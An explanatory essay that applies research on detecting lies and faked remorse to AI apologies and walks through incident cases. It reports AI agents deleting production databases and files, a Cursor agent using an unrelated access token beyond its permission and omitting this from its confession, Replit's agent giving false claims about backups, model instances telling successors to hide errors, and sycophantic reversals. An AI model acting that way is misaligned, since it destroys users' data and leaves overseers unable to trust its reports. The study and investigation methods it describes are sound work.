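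Both findings could be right, because the liars had different tasks. A suspect hiding knowledge of a crime wants to show nothing, while someone faking remorse has to show sadness and may overdo it. People who call an emergency line to report a killing they know more about than they admit may also overdo their emotions. In *Deception Cues During High-Risk Situations*, Markey, Feeney and colleagues (2022) had judges rate 82 calls reporting killings on 86 possible cues, and the deceptive callers tended to seem self-dramatising, moody, worried and nervous. An observer therefore has to know what a liar would be trying to display before deciding whether a still face or a changeable one is suspicious, since treating both as signs of lying would cast suspicion on almost everyone.

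Burgoon also doubts that each emotion has its own recognisable expression. She cites an experiment in which participants watched the scene in *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Eleven reported feeling surprise, but none of them made the expression that psychologists associate with it. If people often feel an emotion without making the expected expression, the lack of that expression is poor evidence that they are faking.

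### How accurately people judge

Research suggests that people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth, even when they can draw on an overall impression that no list of cues captures. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. People without training or special equipment classified 54 percent of statements correctly, when guessing would be right half the time. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, so they tended to believe what they heard.

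People are about as accurate at judging whether tears are real. Van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues (2020), in *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image*, showed 202 people eight silent clips lasting two to seven seconds, four of people really crying and four of actors. Viewers were right 57 percent of the time. They mistook 38 percent of the genuine crying for acting and nearly half of the acted crying for real.

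Viewers' mistakes affected how reliable they thought the criers were. On a 100-point scale, they gave an average of 55 to people whose tears they believed and 27 to people whose tears they thought were fake. Whether the tears were genuine made almost no difference, as genuine criers averaged 43 and actors 41. A sincere person whose distress looks unconvincing can therefore be judged as harshly as someone caught faking. The clips were very short and had no sound, so a judge who watches a defendant speak has more to go on, though much of that extra information may be the kind of cue that has failed elsewhere.

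Studies of how well police detect lies have had mixed results. Van Roeyen and colleagues cite a study of televised appeals in which police officers were right 50 percent of the time and did no better than other people. Shen and colleagues cite a study of high-stakes lies in real life in which police were right 72 percent of the time and other observers 68 percent. High stakes may make some lies easier to detect because liars have more to fear. According to Shen and colleagues, Hartwig and Bond reply that high stakes also frighten honest people and can make them look just as inconsistent.

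Airport security officers have applied this research on a much larger scale. Burgoon cites testimony to the US Congress that only 0.6 percent of the 61,000 passengers whom behaviour-detection officers referred to law enforcement in 2011 and 2012 were arrested. This suggests that the signs the officers watched for were common among people who had done nothing that called for arrest, though the figure does not show how many dangerous passengers they missed.

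Ten Brinke, Dayna Stimson and Dana Carney argued in 2014 that people can detect lies unconsciously. They showed viewers videos of suspects in a mock theft, some of whom were lying. Viewers judged poorly when asked who had lied, but in a word-sorting task they were quicker to connect words about deception with the liars than with the honest suspects.

Her later explanation is the tipping point account, which Street and Vadillo (2017) describe and dispute in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception after All?* On this account, spotting a liar is useful, but accusing one can damage the accuser's reputation. The mind may therefore react to the liar as a threat but keep the reason out of awareness, so the person becomes wary without confronting anyone. Ten Brinke can thus accept that people do poorly when asked directly whether someone is lying and still hold that they detect lies. *Unconscious deception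 detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments* also describes growing evidence that people sometimes distinguish liars from honest speakers when researchers measure their judgments indirectly.

Critics doubt that the indirect measures reveal anything the direct ones don't. Levine and Charles Bond argued in reply to the 2014 experiment that both kinds of measure gave the same result. Ten Brinke and Carney answered by calling for studies that compare the two directly. Street and Vadillo call the later account controversial because it conflicts with earlier findings that people cannot detect deception.

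Even if ten Brinke is right, her finding would be hard to use in court. An individual viewer can't identify which speaker lied from a small average difference in reaction times across many viewers. Judges also have to give reasons for their decisions, and they cannot cite knowledge they are not aware of having. If that knowledge surfaces as a vague dislike of the defendant, they cannot easily tell it apart from prejudice.

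### When remorse is rewarded

The people being judged can also learn which signs observers want, and they have reason to, because showing emotion may help them. Van Doorn and Kunst (2025), in *The 'emotional defendant effect'*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that defendants who express emotion may do better in decisions about guilt and sentencing than those who show none, depending on the emotion. The effect appeared almost exclusively among students, who took part in 23 of the experiments, while only two involved legal professionals. It might therefore be weaker in real courts, but defendants and their lawyers still have a reason to rehearse if they believe in it.

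Medical tribunals in the United Kingdom decide whether doctors who have done wrong may go on practising. They look for "insight", which they treat as a sign that the doctor is unlikely to repeat the wrong. The term is broad and can include admitting the wrong, understanding its causes and effects, feeling remorse, apologising and taking steps to change. *Professional regulation and attitudinal issues* (Case, 2025) searched 26 years of appeal judgments and found that courts discussed insight increasingly often.

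Expressing remorse can save a career. Case compares two doctors who had each touched a colleague sexually. One expressed remorse, ran seminars for staff about his own misconduct and encouraged junior doctors to speak up. The tribunal saw no risk of repetition and imposed no sanction. The other took no part in the proceedings and expressed no regret, and the tribunal struck him off the medical register. The first doctor may well have been the safer of the two, but anyone who reads about the cases can learn to imitate his conduct.

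Because tribunals expect similar elements each time, a doctor can prepare what Case calls a "redemption script". Consultants now sell training in showing insight, and doctors present course certificates to tribunals as evidence. Case tried some of the online courses and finished a "one-hour" one in about ten minutes, including the quiz and the certificate. Several hearings have cited courses from that provider. Another course seemed to consist largely of AI-generated material. She adds that doctors can now have a chatbot write their expressions of remorse, and that tribunals are unlikely to detect this unless the doctor admits it.

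A sign of remorse separates sincere people from fakers only while fakers find it harder to produce. Once anyone can pay for advice on what to say, saying it mainly shows that a person knows what the tribunal wants. Case warns that doctors who trained abroad may be less likely to have lawyers and professional contacts who can explain what is expected. A sincere doctor without that help can look less remorseful than an insincere one who has it. A doctor can also fail by seeming too prepared, as one did when he gave the impression of treating insight as a box-ticking exercise.

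Rewarding displays of remorse can also make the account of what happened less accurate. Tribunals tend to want doctors to accept full personal responsibility, and have sometimes treated complaints about staffing or management as a lack of insight. But staff shortages contribute to medical errors, and a doctor who leaves them out may sound more remorseful while telling the hospital less about how to prevent the next error. Claude's statement that it deleted Baude's files "through my own carelessness" would meet the tribunals' standard even if a fault in the file-handling software had caused the loss.

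One judge said that tribunals should require evidence of insight and question it openly. Another court found that attending ethics courses and working through a long reading list had no material bearing on a doctor's insight. Case suggests giving more weight to how doctors have managed their response and made amends than to what they say. Doctors can stage good deeds too, but running seminars about one's own misconduct takes more time and is more humbling than buying a certificate.

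### Whether remorse predicts better conduct

Tribunals look for sincere insight because they assume it makes a doctor safer. Case argues that nobody can be confident of this, and calls for research into what happens to doctors over the long term. She notes that such research could identify doctors who persuaded a tribunal and then did wrong again, but would probably miss those who failed to persuade one and would have practised safely, because struck-off doctors have no chance to show it.

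Research on prisoners offers some support for the assumption. In *Two Faces of Shame*, June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014) measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt and to shame. Psychologists usually use "guilt" to mean feeling bad about an act and "shame" to mean feeling bad about oneself. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. Shame had mixed effects, partly because it led some inmates to blame others. A German study of young prisoners by Daniela Hosser and her colleagues (2008) also linked guilt at the start of a sentence to less reoffending, and shame to more.

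These findings make it reasonable to care whether an offender feels guilty, but they are far from enough to justify judging an offender by their manner in court. The inmates reported their own feelings to researchers, and the American study measured a general tendency to feel guilt rather than remorse for a particular crime. People prone to guilt may also differ in other ways that keep them out of trouble. An observer would have to infer a feeling from a display, then future behaviour from that feeling, with a good chance of error at both steps. Shame makes this harder because a bowed head could express either guilt or shame, and the two may predict different behaviour.

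Lies about intentions, including insincere promises, are also hard to detect. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, asked ferry passengers to tell the truth or lie about their travel plans. An earlier study had found that honest passengers mentioned more specific times, but this close replication found no such difference.

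Even a perfect judge of sincerity could not be sure that a speaker will keep a promise. A doctor who is truly sorry for a fatal mistake, for example, may return to the same understaffed ward and make it again.

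## Reading the wording, hesitation and voice of an AI apology

Ten Brinke's cues depend on four conditions, which AI systems only partly meet. The speaker's real state has to differ from the one they show. Something the speaker controls poorly, such as the forehead, has to show signs of the real state. Faking has to take effort, because that effort causes the hesitation. Researchers also need known cases of both real and faked remorse to learn which signs separate them.

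### Whether the conditions hold

The tone of an AI system's writing can differ from its internal state. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence its behavior. Artificially strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes while its writing still read as calm. Whether any such pattern amounts to remorse is a separate question.

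A poorly controlled channel is harder to find in a chatbot's apology than in a person's. A person's involuntary expressions can conflict with their deliberate ones, but a single process produces all of a chatbot's text, and training can change any feature of the wording. That process also leaves by-products, such as the amount of reasoning before the reply and the probability the model gave each word. Developers have less reason to make these look sincere, so they are better places than the wording to look for leakage.

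Faking remorse also takes less effort for a model than for a person. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its reply, so producing the word "sorry" takes no more work when the apology is insincere. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a harder reply can still take more tokens.

Researchers studying AI apologies most lack cases in which they know whether the remorse is real or faked. Ten Brinke's students could say whether they regretted what they had done. Researchers can order an AI system to state a falsehood and be sure the statement is false, but they have no comparable way to produce a false regret. Most of the evidence on AI cues therefore concerns false statements.

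| Human cue | Nearest counterpart in an AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many emotions, changing quickly | Expressions of an avatar or robot | No value, because designers or software choose them |
| "Um", "er" and pauses | Fillers and pauses in synthetic speech | No established value, because they are learned or designed |
| Slow reply | Delay before the answer | Almost no value, because it depends on computing load |
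| Mental effort | Number of reasoning tokens | Higher on average when researchers order a lie, but unproven for apologies |
| Searching for words | Low probability of the chosen words | Reflects uncertainty about wording, and training alters it |
| Tentative language | Hedging and answering with questions | Worked in one game, as a comparison between two agents |
| Few checkable details | Vague amounts, people and dates | Weak sign of falsehood, but a good reason to ask for specifics |
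| Overcompensation | Excessive contrition | Mostly reflects training and the user's tone |

### Faces, voices and delays

An engineer programs a robot's facial movements, or software selects them to suit the words. Harland and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot expressed regret by looking down and covering its face with its hands. The experimenters chose this gesture to test it, whereas a person might make it without meaning to. Users did not prefer it to spoken approaches, although two other teams found that gestures and facial expressions made an apology more effective. Anyone who coded such a face frame by frame, as ten Brinke's team did with the students, would be studying the animation. A sudden smile during an avatar's sorrowful expression could simply mean that the animation software matched the wrong expression to a sentence.

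Synthetic voices have a similar problem. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a detective game, players question two AI agents, one of which is allowed to lie. The language model writes each answer, and a separate program can then read it aloud. Each agent's voice depends on its label in the game, not on which one is the liar. The speech program receives only the text, so a tremor in the voice could not reveal anything more about the model that wrote it.

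Some other assistants generate speech directly, without a separate program to read text aloud. Their fillers and pauses come from the human recordings in their training data, or from a designer who wanted the speech to sound natural. Such a system could, in principle, have learned that people hesitate when they lie, and so hesitate when it says something false. But a listener could rely on that hesitation as a cue only after someone had tested it on that system.

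Asking a second AI to judge the recording may add a new error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of language models as lie detectors for human statements, found that the models often associated "uh" and "um" with deception. GPT-4o relied on these fillers less than Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. A model that makes this association could classify an assistant's speech as deceptive because designers had added fillers to make it sound natural.

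A delay before the apology is even weaker evidence of whether it is sincere. The wait depends on the network, the load on the company's computers and how much the model writes before its visible reply. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, randomised the order of their test conditions partly to stop network trouble and hardware load from distorting the results. A user who receives one slow apology has no comparable way to rule out these causes.

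### Reasoning as a form of hesitation

Morales's team focused instead on the number of reasoning tokens, which does not depend on how busy the computers are. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions under three instructions: to play someone who always tells the truth, someone who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether the answer is true.

All three models reasoned longer when lying than when telling the truth. Google's Gemma used about 11 percent more tokens, OpenAI's GPT-OSS about twice as many, and Alibaba's Qwen about three times as many. Gemma also skipped reasoning on 28 percent of the truthful trials, compared with 6 percent of the lying ones. In the written reasoning, the models often found the right answer, ruled it out and then chose among the wrong ones. This resembles the psychologists' explanation of why lying takes people more effort.

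The results for the bullshitter role make that explanation less convincing. All three models reasoned longer as bullshitters than as truth-tellers. The researchers had expected the bullshitter role to need the least reasoning, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to keep track of it. GPT-OSS picked the right answer 76 percent of the time as a bullshitter and still used about twice as many tokens as when told to be truthful, so giving false answers cannot explain most of the extra reasoning. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have needed it to understand an unusual role, or to reconcile the role with their training to be honest.

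Self-interruption is ambiguous in the same way. In Qwen's reasoning, "Wait" sometimes introduced text about what the liar role required, and sometimes text about whether the role was a test of its safety rules. A reader could easily mistake either for someone catching themselves in a lie.

An AI agent that has just deleted a user's files has normally not been told to play a liar. If it reasons for a long time before apologising, it may be reading the logs to find out what went wrong, which the user should want. The number of reasoning tokens can be easy to get, since OpenAI's API reports it even though the reasoning stays hidden. To interpret it, a user would need to know how long the same model usually reasons before a similar honest apology.

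The probability a model gives each word it chooses is another possible measure of hesitation. A model that gives its chosen word a probability of 40 percent is less certain of it than one that gives it 99 percent. But a word can also have a low probability because there are several good ways to finish the sentence. A stock phrase such as "I apologise for any inconvenience" may have a high probability because it is common, which doesn't show that the speaker means it.

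Training can also change these probabilities without making the model much more accurate. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared the same models before and after post-training. They measured how far each model's preferred answer was ahead of the runner-up. Post-training multiplied this lead by about two to twenty, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. A model can therefore look sure of its words mainly because of how its developer trained it.

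### Hedging and vague wording

Writing gives an observer less evidence than speech, even when the writer is human. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) notes that the effects of mental effort are more pronounced in speech than in text. It also describes hedging as self-protection, because a liar who avoids definite statements is harder to catch.

The agents in the game *RogueAI* showed this kind of pattern. Candussio and colleagues ran the game for three days at an Italian science festival, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 playing both agents, and analysed 415 completed games.

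| Feature of the agents' answers | Truthful agent | Agent allowed to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions put back to the player, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average length | 75.1 words | 70.7 words |

Players identified the deceptive agent 56.6 percent of the time, close to the 54 percent accuracy of people judging human lies. A simple statistical model based on these features and the use of ellipses was right 75.6 percent of the time. Its best clue was whether an agent answered with a question. Players mostly tested what the agents claimed and paid little attention to style. Those who accused an agent directly did worse than the others (50.6 percent correct versus 60.2 percent), perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

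The statistical model had a large advantage over someone reading a real apology, because it could compare a liar's answers with a truthful agent's answers about the same events. A single hedged answer is much weaker evidence. Hedges were 1.8 times as common in the deceptive agent's answers, but one in six truthful answers also contained them. The deceptive agent was also playing the culprit in a detective story, so it may have written the way guilty characters do in fiction. The researchers tested only one model, in Italian and in three invented cases, and cues often fail in new settings.

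Vagueness may be a more useful cue. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared neutral texts with misinformation that researchers had asked two small models to write. The misinformation contained phrases such as "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months" about 0.9 to 1.7 times per paragraph, and the neutral texts contained none. The genre may explain part of the difference, since a made-up local news story has to refer to officials who don't exist. But the phrases also make a claim harder to check, which is a problem whether or not the claim is false.

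An apology that mentions "some files" deserves a follow-up question about which files, when and by what command. The reply will be more useful than any impression of the original wording, because the user can check it. A lack of detail alone is not enough to show that an apology is insincere. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the language models labeled 67 reviews as lacking detail and classified all of them as deceptive, but 13 were truthful.

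### Where the contrite style comes from

A model can also seem to overcompensate. *VicSim* (2025) found that language models playing crime victims in conversations with emergency dispatchers expressed more emotion when they invented facts. This resembles the way a person trying to convince someone shows more emotion. But the models were playing distressed people throughout, and inventing a detail in a simulation is different from trying to hide a lack of remorse. A simpler explanation for strong contrition in an ordinary assistant is that its developer trained it to answer that way.

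Post-training shapes the style in several ways. Developers can show the model examples of good replies, which it learns to imitate. They can also ask people to compare pairs of replies, then use those comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. The language model then produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If raters like quick, humble apologies, the model will learn to produce them, even if nobody writes a rule about apologising.

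According to Anthropic, developers ask the assistant to be helpful and honest and to avoid harm, but they cannot cover every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with human behaviour learned in pretraining. Post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5's patterns for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. A subdued tone after a mistake may therefore reflect this general change rather than the particular mistake.

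Reward models may also favour answers that give in to the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they had preferred the right answer, this time adding a user's opinion that a wrong answer was correct. On multiple-choice maths questions, the reward models switched to the user's wrong answer between 25 and 87 percent of the time. These tests did not include apologies, but training with such a reward model could reward a language model for taking the user's side in a dispute.

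Apologies may also be good for business. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest positive predictor of students' continued engagement, while its plainly wrong answers predicted less engagement. The apologies may not have kept the students talking, since an apology often follows a correction, and a student who bothers to correct a chatbot is already engaged. Still, a company that selected models for engagement could unintentionally end up with more apologetic ones.

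The resulting apologies often sound alike. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophy essay, describes a conversation in which a user asked a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 for links to its sources. The chatbot declined and apologised "for any inconvenience this may cause". When the user asked why, it gave a reason and repeated the apology. It apologised in a way that acknowledged its failings in that conversation only after the user complained that its excuses made no sense. The user's pressure produced the more specific apology, so specificity alone does not show that regret was there from the start.

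Researchers can also change the style of an apology while keeping everything else the same. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of users' preferences, the researchers wrote empathic, explanatory and rote apologies for the same chatbot errors, each followed by the same offer of repair. The empathic version began with "I'm so sorry" and dwelt on the possible harm to the user. A developer can make a similar change across millions of conversations, and the warmer wording would then reflect the developer's choice rather than the individual error.

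### Apologising when nothing was wrong

An apology is a reliable sign that a model has recognised a mistake only if models rarely apologise for correct answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models responded when users challenged their answers. The challenges came from templates and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. About 96 percent of the original answers to factual questions were correct.

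Across all types of question, the models apologised in 33 percent of their 32,340 replies, and 59 percent of those apologies came with the original claim unchanged. Calculated from the reported figures, the apology rate was about 39 percent in replies that changed or dropped the claim and 30 percent in replies that kept it. An apology was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely when the model changed or dropped its claim, so it gives users very little help in telling whether the model did so.

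Tone had a larger effect. Models apologised in 22.5 percent of replies to mild challenges and 42.4 percent of replies to strong ones, although the criticism was the same. "That's completely false" contains no more evidence than "I don't think that's quite right". The researchers did not report apology rates separately for right and wrong answers, so the exact rate of unnecessary apologies is unknown. But the factual answers contained so few errors that most of the apologies for them were probably unnecessary.

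Some models also abandon the correct answer. Yao and colleagues asked small open models factual questions and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models with only pretraining largely kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version abandoned them more often than the model it came from. Even on the questions where they had been most confident, released models abandoned 6 to 52 percent of their correct answers. When the user instead suggested a specific wrong answer, post-trained models adopted it 61 to 100 percent of the time.

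The models in that experiment had to answer with a single letter, without a chance to think the objection over. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models have space to reason after a challenge, they correct themselves more often than they give in. A user who doubts an answer can therefore reasonably ask the model to check it, if the model has space to reason.

Models also differ in how often they change their answers. In the test of 14 models, GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. The same words of apology are therefore much more likely to accompany a changed answer when they come from the DeepSeek model. Newer models have replaced the strongest ones in that study, so users would need current figures for the model they are using.

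Claude made its admission before Baude had noticed that his files were missing, so pressure from him cannot explain it. This makes the admission more informative than an apology that follows a complaint. The contrite wording is no more informative, though, because post-training can shape the tone of an unprompted confession just as well.

### What users hear as sincerity

Harland and colleagues reviewed 85 works on AI apology and found that users' impressions of an apology's sincerity varied with its style. In two experiments, users thought an apology more sincere when the system made fun of itself, for example by saying it had "rocks in my head". Humour without an apology seemed insincere. In another experiment, users found a chatbot's apology unsatisfying because it seemed unnatural, possibly due to its odd phrasing.

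Other results conflict. One team found that a serious apology made a system seem more likeable and intelligent than a casual one, while several others found that users preferred a casual approach. Systems that blamed themselves usually did better than those that blamed something else, but in one pair of experiments this held only for agents that looked human. With machine-like agents, blaming an outside cause repaired trust better. Researchers normally wrote these apologies in advance, so the differences came from presentation rather than from how sorry the systems were.

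Users also respond to explanations that sound informative. Kraus and colleagues compared three explanations for a robot's failure. "Something went wrong" did no better than no explanation, "I was confused for a moment" did worse, and "my sensor information was unclear" did best. The technical explanation would be useful if true, because someone could clean or replace the sensor. But users can find it convincing without checking the sensor, and a language model can write an equally technical explanation for a fault that never occurred.

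A promise to improve can win trust and then lose it. In an experiment by Albayram and colleagues, one system said "I promise to do better next time" after errors, and another said "I cannot do better than this." The promise raised trust more at first, but performance stayed the same, and trust fell sharply once users saw that the promise was empty. Users found the pessimistic message more believable and less frustrating. Harland and colleagues found no study in which a system made such a promise and then improved, so these experiments cannot show whether users can tell a promise the system will keep from one it won't.

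### Repeating ten Brinke's experiment on a model

A better test of the cues would follow ten Brinke's design and compare real with faked remorse for wrongs the speaker actually committed. This design could also be used with an AI agent.

1. Researchers give the agent hundreds of file-handling tasks in a sealed test environment and keep the runs in which it does damage against its instructions. The logs record these wrongs in full.
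2. They copy each conversation at the point just after the damage. In one copy, they ask the agent to tell the user what happened. In the other, they also instruct it to show remorse that it does not have. The two replies then have exactly the same history, which is a closer match than two stories told by the same student.
3. They make further copies in which the agent describes the damage without apologising, exaggerates its remorse, or plays an unusual role unrelated to sincerity. The last of these checks whether any extra reasoning comes from pretending or only from following a strange instruction.
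4. They collect several replies from each copy, because a model's wording varies from one attempt to the next. Coders who have not seen the instructions label the emotion in each sentence and count hedges and checkable details. Software records the reasoning tokens and word probabilities.
5. They choose the cues and set their weights on half of the incidents, then test them on the other half and on a different model.

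Researchers could also use the labels from the fourth step to test for emotional turbulence in text, applying the same sequential analysis to sentences instead of video frames. They would have to account for a trained habit of ending replies on a helpful note, which could produce the same pattern in every apology.

It is hard to decide which apologies to label genuine. The agent's ordinary apology may be only a style produced by post-training. If so, both copies contain faked remorse, but only one contains an instruction to fake it. A cue that separated the two would then detect the instruction, and would fail on ordinary insincere apologies, which have no such instruction.

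Asking the agent whether it was really sorry would not settle whether its apology was sincere, because the answer comes from the same model and the same training as the apology. Researchers would have to verify the answer as well.

Researchers could instead label the apologies by the agent's behaviour. Suppose they train one version of the agent to check where a folder leads before deleting anything, and another only to apologise well for deleting the wrong files. Both might write "I will check before I delete anything", but only the first has learned to check. Researchers could confirm this by giving both versions the same chance to repeat the mistake, and then look for differences between their apologies.

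Researchers can verify this label, but it shows only whether a changed tendency lies behind a promise, not whether the agent regrets anything. The change also need not affect the wording, since both versions may apologise in exactly the same words if the researchers train them on the same model apologies.

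## Questioning the system about what it did and why

Unlike a judge questioning a defendant, a user who has just lost files to an AI agent can save the whole conversation, return to a point before the first question, ask again in different words, and compare every answer with a list of the commands the agent ran. The order of the questions matters because each one enters the agent's context and affects what it writes next.

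### The procedure

1. Stop the agent, withdraw its access and save the logs. These include the conversation, the commands and their output, any written reasoning, the agent's notes to itself and the records of the company that hosts the data. An agent that keeps working can overwrite evidence, even while trying to repair the damage. Saving the logs first rules out the possibility that the record changed after the event.
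2. Keep anything the agent volunteered, then ask for an account without mentioning a fault: "List the commands you have run since noon and what each one changed." Whatever the agent admits at this stage did not come from an accusation.
3. Ask again in neutral wording, both in saved copies of the conversation and in new conversations that contain only the log. If the story changes with the wording, the wording was producing part of it. A new conversation also rules out the possibility that the agent is only repeating its earlier answer.
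4. Split the account into separate statements and compare each checkable one with the record. This catches an account that is consistent but wrong.

An agent's notes can shape its later answers. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers a set of reports that OpenAI published that September. *OpenAI Model Told Itself It Was ‘Freed’ From Human Control* (Global Market News, 2026) reports that instances of one model in training used task summaries to instruct later instances to hide errors from the user. OpenAI warned against using the incidents to estimate how often this happens. Still, an agent that has read such a note could give a false account that began several contexts earlier.

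A model given only the log in a new conversation has no memory of the incident, so it reads the log much as an investigator reads a file. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's reading of one user's log after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted most of the files on a Mac. Claude pointed to a delete command ending in "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. The user could confirm this by looking at the line, but the line alone cannot establish that the agent included those characters "accidentally", as Claude also wrote.

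Repeating a question helps remove random variation in the answers. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) questioned models ten times about each task and kept a detail only if it appeared in at least half of the answers. Agreement among the answers is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people would be, because the same model wrote all of them and may make the same mistake each time.

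It also helps to ask, in a separate copy, about a fault that never occurred. The blog AI Weirdness describes how ChatGPT apologised when asked to revisit an imaginary conversation in which it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. If an agent also confesses to deleting a folder that is still there, its confession to the real deletion deserves little weight.

The comparison with the record should cover the damage and its cause as well as the act. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as colleagues, has a category for agents that pass on an unverified cause or reason as confirmed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) lists failures that include reporting actions the agent never took, misstating whether a service is running, and apologizing reflexively when criticized.

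### Replit's agent and its "panic"

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). In an early message quoted by Hackaday (2025), the agent wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it, but did not mention its own part in the loss.

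The agent named the command it had run only later. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes it as writing that it ran the command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". This explanation needs checking, whether or not software can panic. If the database was already empty, the command did not destroy the data. If the data was still there, something must have made the database look empty, such as a query that failed or went to the wrong place. A log showing an empty result before the command would support the agent's account of the order of events.

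The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back and that no backups existed. Both claims were wrong, and he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Hackaday nevertheless reported that Replit had no such feature, repeating the agent's error as fact. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer, but trying the rollback would have been a better test than asking another question.

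In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that Lemkin also asked the agent to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea. A letter the agent was told to write is not evidence of remorse, and its self-reproach stays in the context, where it can influence the agent's later responses.

Replit's agent blamed its own judgement for the data loss, calling it "a catastrophic failure on my part". But Heise reports that Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and the live product. That arrangement had let a bad command reach live data, and the company responded by separating them.

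### The agent that listed its broken rules

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, then asked the agent to explain what had happened. Crane published the agent's confession in full, and it became famous for its list of broken rules.

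| Statement in the confession | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted a storage volume through the hosting company's interface for software | The host's records | Correct |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The conversation | Crane agrees |
| Its rules forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" | The agent's instructions | The wording fits, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command |
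| It had not read the host's documentation first | The pages and files it opened | The agent's log would settle this |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Reasoning written before the command | The confession alone cannot establish this |

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, says that the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. The agent could read those instructions, so it could quote them accurately without any insight into why it had acted. It also stretched a rule about git, a tool for tracking versions of files, to cover cloud storage, so its admission that "I violated every principle I was given" is broader than that rule supports.

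To delete the volume, the agent searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses. The confession also does not mention the search or the token. Anyone who treated it as complete would have missed conduct that matters a great deal for preventing a repeat, because an agent that looks for tokens can get around limits on the access it has been given.

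In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's account. The token had the widest access Railway offered, and the interface the agent used deleted data immediately, although Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the interface.

Crane's first account of the damage was also too bleak. He believed his most recent recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway kept separate disaster backups and restored the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. A user checking an agent's claim that data is gone should therefore ask the hosting company, since the screen can also be wrong.

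### The 48,000 files

In the September 2026 case, the agent had not been accused of anything when it told the developer to stop and read its message, then wrote "I broke something". According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, its cleaning script had already finished by then, so the message could not prevent the deletion. It could still help, because continuing to use a computer can overwrite deleted files that might otherwise be recoverable.

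According to the developer's reconstruction, an older script could not update the test copy in place, so the agent wrote a replacement to delete that copy first. Antipov reports that the replacement's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 of these to the old copy, which leaves the 48,218 in the headlines. That total is only as accurate as the developer's count of the old copy. The developer's original post has since disappeared from Reddit, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, so that count is harder to check.

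The deletion also damaged the project's git history. InternetUA reports that the index survived but the stored contents did not, so git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. An agent that looked only at the list could have reported in good faith that the work was safe, though trying to open a few of the files would have exposed the mistake.

### Why an unprompted report is better evidence

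An agent that had not noticed the deletion, or was hiding it, would not have sent that message. An apology after an accusation does much less to rule out either possibility. Alnasser and colleagues tested 14 models and found that they apologised almost as readily when they kept their claims as when they dropped them. An accusation also supplies much of the confession's content. A user who writes "you deleted my database during a freeze" has already named the act, the object and the broken rule, which the agent would have to identify itself in an unprompted report.

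The agent's report should say what the agent itself did. Claude's message to Baude did this, but the early message from Replit's agent described an empty database as if someone else might have emptied it. In a case described by Futurism, Claude told the developer Nick Davidov that it needed to "stop and be honest" about a mistake. The valuable part of its message named the delete command its script had run and explained that Claude had mistaken a folder of family photographs for an empty one.

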